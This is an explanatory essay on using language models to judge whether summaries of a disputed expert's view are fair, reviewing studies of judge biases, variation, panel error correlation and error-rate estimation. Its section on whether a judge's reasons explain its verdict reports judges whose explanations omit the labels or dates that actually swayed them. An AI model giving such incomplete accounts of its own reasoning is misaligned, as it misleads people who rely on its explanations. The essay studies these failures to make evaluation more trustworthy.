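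Readers of Overcoming Bias mostly attacked the claim about neutrality. One objected that all sides already accuse models of bias, and that nobody can refute the charge because nobody can trace how a model reached its verdict. Such critics could also cite the political leanings that researchers have measured in models. But Hanson's premise is only that people distrust models less than they distrust a partisan economist, which could be true even if they distrust both. A survey could test this by showing people the same verdict, attributed to either a model or an economist, but no one seems to have done so.

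Another reader worried that models are so easy to manipulate that debaters would just search for phrases that trick them. A third predicted that whoever spoke last would have a major advantage, because models tend to agree with whatever they read last. Carro and colleagues had their debaters write at the same time to reduce that risk. Hanson's shared deadlines also prevent either debater from answering the other's final argument, although one text still has to come first in the prompt.

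Agreeing on a framework could settle less of the dispute than it appears to. If the expert agreed to a judge trained on economic efficiency, she would learn from its verdict whether mandatory testing is efficient, but she might think that a one in ten chance of catastrophe calls for a different standard. The choice of model could be just as contentious, since the two versions of Claude in the consumer cases differed on the burden of proof.

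Hanson's format would make summaries of an opponent's view easier to check, although it has no step in which debaters write them, because each debater has to publish a short, dated statement of their own position. A model could check a critic's summary against that statement instead of searching through 20 years of papers for the expert's current view.

### Has anyone tried it?

There seems to be no documented case of disputing experts letting a model check their summaries of each other, though some may have done so privately. Hanson's proposal doesn't seem to have led to a debate either. When a reader urged him to try it with one of two friends, Hanson replied that one doesn't debate policy and the other agrees with him too much.

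*Anti-Debate* (Boeree, 2026) describes an event that came close. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, and Dean Ball, a policy writer, debated whether governments should regulate advanced AI. Each then had to steelman the other's view, attack his own arguments and look for a synthesis. Boeree asked readers whom they found more compelling, but her announcement doesn't mention a model as referee. Also, even a very good steelman may not be a fair summary.

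The Habermas Machine, the subject of *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, uses a model to mediate between members of the public who disagree, rather than between rival experts. The model writes statements for the group and does not judge how its members describe each other.

Kokotajlo and Ball could have tested a model referee with little extra work. Each would summarize the other's position, then mark the errors in the summary of his own. A model would mark both summaries without seeing the men's corrections. Where its marks differed from theirs, other readers could check the summaries against the men's own writing to see whether the model had missed a distortion or the man being summarized had objected to an accurate but unwelcome description.

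## Which procedures make a model's verdict more trustworthy?

Anyone with a chatbot can guard against many of the failures described so far. The table gives a seven-step procedure that the critic could use on each of the five summaries of the expert's statement.

| Step | Failure it addresses | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Supply the original statement | The judge guesses her view from memory or from the summary | Views that she has changed or explained elsewhere |
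| 2. Remove names, sides and comments | Asker effect, author labels, hints | The judge's own leaning on the topic |
| 3. Ask for specific errors, with quotations | A single score that hides which fault the judge found | Disagreement about which points matter |
| 4. When comparing two summaries, swap their order | Position bias | A steady preference for the wrong summary |
| 5. Repeat the run in new conversations | Random variation | Errors that the model makes every time |
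| 6. Use models from different makers | Quirks of one model, including self-preference | Errors that the models share |
| 7. Let the expert reply | Misreadings that only she would notice | Her wish to look good |

For the first three steps, the critic could paste in the statement as Text A and the summary as Text B, with a prompt like this:

> Text B is a summary of Text A. List any claim in B that A does not support, any point missing from B that a reader would need to understand the author's position, any claim that is stronger or weaker in B than in A, and any reason in B that differs from the author's. Quote the exact words from both texts where possible. Mark each error as serious or minor. If there are no errors, answer "none".

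A good judge should find no serious error in S1. For S2, it should quote "expects" next to "perhaps a one in ten chance". For S3, it should quote "though not a halt" and report that the summary has no equivalent. It should report that S4 leaves out the one-in-ten estimate, which is her main reason for testing. For S5, it should report that nothing in her statement supports the claims about cost and laxer countries.

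Step 2 also means leaving out any argument that the summary is fair. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges that handle images as well as text. They rejected wrong answers 12 to 14 percentage points less often when the answers came with a plausible explanation. Judges accepted 36 to 39 per cent of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" when a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10 per cent when the added explanation offered no support.

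The expert's reply in step 7 could mislead a judge in the same way, so she should answer with quotations from her own writing instead of arguments. The critic should then add the quotations to Text A and run the check again in a new conversation. If the expert likes S5, that doesn't make it faithful, but she can adopt its argument from then on.

### Specific questions and checklists

A general question about accuracy can be almost useless. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had three judges rate explanations of why someone's request had been denied. Asked whether the reasons were correct, the judges gave 84 to 89 per cent of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings scored only 0.56 to 0.62 on how often they placed an explanation whose advice would work above one whose advice would not, where guessing scores 0.5. One of the judges, Luna, scored 0.97 when asked whether changing exactly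 the facts the explanation named would get the request allowed.

The ratings for correctness barely tracked whether the explanations were faithful either, at 0.54 to 0.56, even though the second question asked directly about what the researchers were measuring.

Breaking a judgement into parts doesn't always help. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had 12 model judges compare chatbot answers on five criteria, such as relevance and truthfulness. When the judges also had to give reasons, all 12 agreed less with people if they assessed each criterion in a separate call. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) likewise found that checklists don't always improve a model's evaluations.

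According to *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a good checklist item covers one necessary requirement that a judge can verify from the text, and common mistakes include vague items and items that combine two requirements. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) reports that language models often ticked an item when a paper gave the required information for only some of its statistical models, while people marked it as incomplete. An item about a halt should therefore require the summary to say that the opponent rejects one, rather than to cover her view.

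A model can draft the list, but someone who knows the subject should check it. *ExpertLongBench* (2025) compared GPT-4o's checklists with those of experts in law, medicine and chemistry, and found that the model's lists missed important items and included others that were too broad. GPT-4o is now old, but an expert is still the best person to name her own main points.

### Do a judge's reasons explain its verdict?

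Users often trust a verdict because the explanation sounds sensible, but the explanation may omit what produced the verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested this by having five open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge summaries. In most of their experiments, a language model wrote two paraphrases with the same content. The researchers labelled one as a language model's work and the other as the output of an older summarising program. The labels were irrelevant, so a good judge would have called a tie.

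The researchers compared three ways of asking:

1. The judge gave a verdict and a short explanation.
2. The judge first considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency.
3. The judge wrote notes on those four criteria with exact quotations, could not change the notes afterwards, and scored the summaries from the notes alone.

When the judges saw no labels, they almost never called a tie with the first method, but they called one 82 to 94 per cent of the time with the third. The researchers also showed the judges the wrong labels, then revealed the right ones. The judges changed their verdict in 76 to 85 per cent of cases with the first method, 76 to 82 per cent with the second and 5 to 22 per cent with the third. Some of the third method's stability comes from its design, since a judge that can't revise its notes has little reason to revise its verdict and can't correct any mistakes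 in them.

The second method was also the most vulnerable to padding. When the researchers added redundant text to one summary, 9 to 14 per cent of verdicts shifted in that summary's favour, compared with 4 to 11 per cent with the first method and at most 2 per cent with the third. Naming the criteria therefore cannot replace requiring quotations.

Tapwal and colleagues also report that the judges' explanations changed greatly when labels appeared, even when the verdict stayed the same. They measured the change on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible) and got 0.75 to 0.81. By their formula, two texts with nothing in common would score about 0.5, so scores this high for two explanations of the same verdict are hard to believe.

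*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence. The study attached invented labels to pairs of answers and then swapped them. Swapping the dates 1950 and 2025 changed GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first of two factual answers by 30 percentage points, yet its explanations never mentioned the dates. A judge may have good reason to prefer a recent answer to a factual question, but its explanation should then include that reason. Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 57 per cent of its explanations, but its rate still shifted by 32 points. All six judges in the study are now old models.

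A model's explanation is weak evidence that its verdict is right, even when the explanation fits the verdict. Mikhailov and colleagues found that model judges gave reasons supporting their verdicts even when people disagreed with those verdicts.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) measured how explanations affect their readers. Participants judged AI answers to science and mathematics problems too hard for them to solve. Half of the answers were wrong.

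| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 54% |
| Answer and a case for it | 75% | 57% |
| Answer and a case for and against it | 68% | 47% |

The last column is calculated from the researchers' other figures. Only the two-sided explanation led people to accept more right answers and clearly fewer wrong ones. But each group had just 25 people, and participants who read the model's full reasoning judged as many answers correctly as those who read the two-sided explanation. The result is therefore only a modest reason to ask a model judge for the best cases for and against a summary's fairness.

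People also check less carefully when they like the result. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people often overlooked flawed reasoning when they agreed with its conclusion, and that omissions were the hardest flaw to spot. A critic who gets a "none" for S3 is in that position. Experience may not help enough, since participants in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) still followed an assistant's advice 61 per cent of the time after it had been wrong four times in a row.

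The critic should therefore treat the quotations as the useful part of the answer, because anyone can check whether the expert wrote "perhaps", regardless of why the model pointed it out.

### How much do identical runs differ?

Chatbots normally choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. Programmers can reduce this randomness by setting a parameter called the temperature to zero, but some variation remains. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times on the same material at a temperature of zero. On one set of comparisons between chatbot answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13 per cent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro about 5 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5 and 10 per cent. Most of Gemini's verdicts never changed, but on the comparisons where its verdict varied, it flipped about 40 per cent of the time.

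The variation can be larger at ordinary settings. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two older OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, a model's verdict differed from its majority verdict in 13.6 per cent of runs. Each run presented the answers in random order, so position bias probably caused some of these reversals.

Newer judges still change some verdicts when they apply a checklist twice. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), Luna assessed 82 items twice and gave the same verdict on 71. A specialised judge, Jev, changed far fewer of its verdicts, and only on items where it had estimated the probability of a pass at close to 50 per cent.

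Overall scores can hide this variation. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that rerunning a comparison of two closely matched models changed 21.2 per cent of the results on individual prompts but moved the overall score by only about one point. That is acceptable for a developer who wants the overall score, but a critic with one summary gets only an individual result, which could change on a rerun.

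Repeating a judgement helps when the judge has a clear tendency. If a judge gives its usual verdict in 80 per cent of runs, the majority of five runs will match that verdict 94 per cent of the time. If it does so in only 60 per cent of runs, the majority will match 68 per cent of the time with five runs and 75 per cent with 11. A three-to-two split therefore mostly shows that the judge has no strong tendency on that case, and more runs are unlikely to settle it.

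### Do panels of models make independent errors?

If several judges each did better than chance and made unrelated mistakes, a majority vote would be much more accurate than any one of them. Kohli (2026) tested this with nine judges from seven makers in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. In the main experiment, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. This task is close to checking a claim in a summary against its source. The answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct.

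The judges often made the same mistakes. Kohli measured how much with a formula from survey statistics, in which *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors:

*effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)*

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9 per cent of the time.

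Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings. If 52 out of 100 people choose one answer and 48 choose another, nine models that give the second answer all count as wrong.

The best single judge scored 71.8 per cent, almost the same as the panel, and on two other collections it beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. But identifying the best judge requires a set of right answers. The nine judges averaged about 67.5 per cent on the main collection, so a critic who can't test the models first would gain a modest 4.5 points, on average, by using the panel instead of picking one judge at random.

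Adding judges to a panel hardly helps. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that even 32 judges provided only about two effective votes on similar tasks. Replacing one or two strong but redundant members of a small panel with different models raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), the two most accurate three-model panels each had one model from OpenAI, one from Anthropic and one from Google, and panels with two models from one maker ranked lower. A panel of three models from three makers is a sensible choice, and there is little reason to pay for a panel of nine.

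Models from different companies can still share a bias. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rate how verbose other models' answers were. The three judges' combined ratings correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. Checking whether the judges agreed would not have exposed this bias, because all three shared it. Similarly, if all three regard S5's arguments as an obvious part of the case for testing, they may all call S5 fair.

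### How many of the flags are correct?

The chance that a flagged summary is unfair depends on the judge's error rates and on how common unfair summaries are. In an invented example, 30 of 100 summaries are unfair, and the judge flags 90 per cent of the unfair ones and 20 per cent of the fair ones. It therefore flags 27 unfair summaries and 14 fair ones, so about 66 per cent of the flagged summaries are unfair.

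| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Fair | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 41 | 59 | 100 |

The judge is correct in 27 of its 41 flags, or about 66 per cent. Its approval is more reliable, since 56 of the 59 summaries it passes are fair, or 95 per cent. If only 10 of the 100 summaries were unfair, the judge would flag 9 of them and 18 fair ones, so only a third of its flags would be correct.

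A second judge helps only if its errors differ from the first judge's. If it had the same error rates but made its mistakes independently, both judges would flag about 24 unfair summaries and 3 fair ones, and 90 per cent of these joint flags would be correct. If it made exactly the same mistakes as the first, the share of correct flags would stay at 66 per cent. Kohli's results suggest that real panels fall between these two cases.

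#### Estimating the error rates

A user can estimate a judge's error rates by testing it on summaries with planted errors. The critic could write 20 fair summaries of the expert's statement in different words, then make an unfair version of each by changing one thing. Some would drop the "perhaps", some would leave out her rejection of a halt, and others would give only her weakest reason or add one she never gave. The critic would then give the judge each of the 40 summaries in a new conversation, using the same prompt. If the judge flags 18 of the unfair summaries and 4 of the fair ones, it catches an estimated 90 per cent of unfair summaries and wrongly flags an estimated 20 per cent of fair ones.

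Because the test is so small, 4 false alarms in 20 fair summaries could plausibly mean a true false-alarm rate anywhere from 8 to 42 per cent. If 30 per cent of real summaries are unfair and the judge catches 90 per cent of them, 83 per cent of its flags would be correct at the lower rate and 48 per cent at the higher. The critic should also ask someone on the other side to confirm that the 20 "fair" summaries are fair.

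Anyone who judges many summaries, such as a forum moderator, can use the same two rates to correct the total. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that statisticians first developed for medical tests. For summaries, it becomes

*share unfair = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)*

In the example, the judge flags 41 per cent of summaries, and (0.41 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20) gives the true 30 per cent. This corrects the total but doesn't show which flags are wrong. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten human-labelled examples of each kind. In one of their examples, narrowing the estimate to a range of ten percentage points took about 200 labels.

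The correction can mislead if the error rates come from a different kind of text. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes a case in which sharing one set of error rates between two models made the better one look worse. Something similar could happen to the two sides of a dispute. Suppose 30 per cent of each side's summaries are unfair and the judge catches 90 per cent of those, but it wrongly flags 20 per cent of the critics' fair summaries and 30 per cent of the supporters'. It would then flag 48 per cent of the supporters' summaries. A moderator who used the critics' error rates would estimate the supporters' unfair share as (0.48 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20), or 40 per cent. The supporters would look less fair than the critics when both are equally fair. The moderator therefore needs planted summaries from both sides that resemble the ones people really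 write.

#### Teaching the judge with a few labels

Human labels can also improve the verdicts. DeliberationJudge needed thousands of ratings, but a few examples may be enough to show a judge where people draw the line between fair and unfair. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) studied judges that rate how relevant a text is to a search topic. When a set of automatically written programs was given 16 human labels per topic, its agreement with people rose by 0.10 to 0.17, on a scale where 1 is perfect. More than half of the gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade. Labels also helped ordinary model judges. The critic could similarly show the judge one summary that people consider barely fair and one that they consider barely unfair, both from a different dispute so that they don't give away the answer.

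*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) combines many model comparisons, with each pair shown in both orders, and a small number of human comparisons. The method first removes each judge's position bias, then uses the human comparisons to set how much weight the models' preferences get. But faults in the human labels carry over to any such method's verdicts. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) warns that its own correction may not protect groups missing from the labelled data. If everyone who supplies labels opposes mandatory testing, the corrected judge will reproduce their idea of fairness.

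### What the precautions cost

Blinding can remove information that the judge needs. The expert writes that "we have always tested powerful technologies before selling them". If she works for an AI company, "we" might mean her industry, but if she is a historian, it probably means society as a whole. A fully blinded judge therefore can't tell whether a critic who writes "she says her industry has always tested its products" is right. The critic can include a neutral description, such as "the author works for an AI company", but this may also lead the judge to guess at her views. Running the check with and without that fact shows whether it changes the verdict. If it does, the critic has to decide whether the fact clarified the expert's words or prompted a stereotype.

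Long checklists can produce trivial complaints. A judge that looks for every omission will report that S1 leaves out the expert's remark about past technologies, and it may add that "costly" is vaguer than "lose us a great deal in medicine". S1 could then receive more complaints than S2, even though only S2 gets her position wrong. The prompt therefore has the judge separate serious errors from minor ones. The critic can test each complaint by checking whether correcting the flaw would change what a reader thinks she wants, why she wants it, or how sure she is.

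The full procedure also takes time, since comparing two summaries in both orders, five times each, with three models requires 30 runs. That may be reasonable when two experts have agreed to accept the result, but not for a comment on a blog. A shorter version is to run the blinded prompt once on each of three models from different developers, check the quotations, and repeat the run only where the models disagree.
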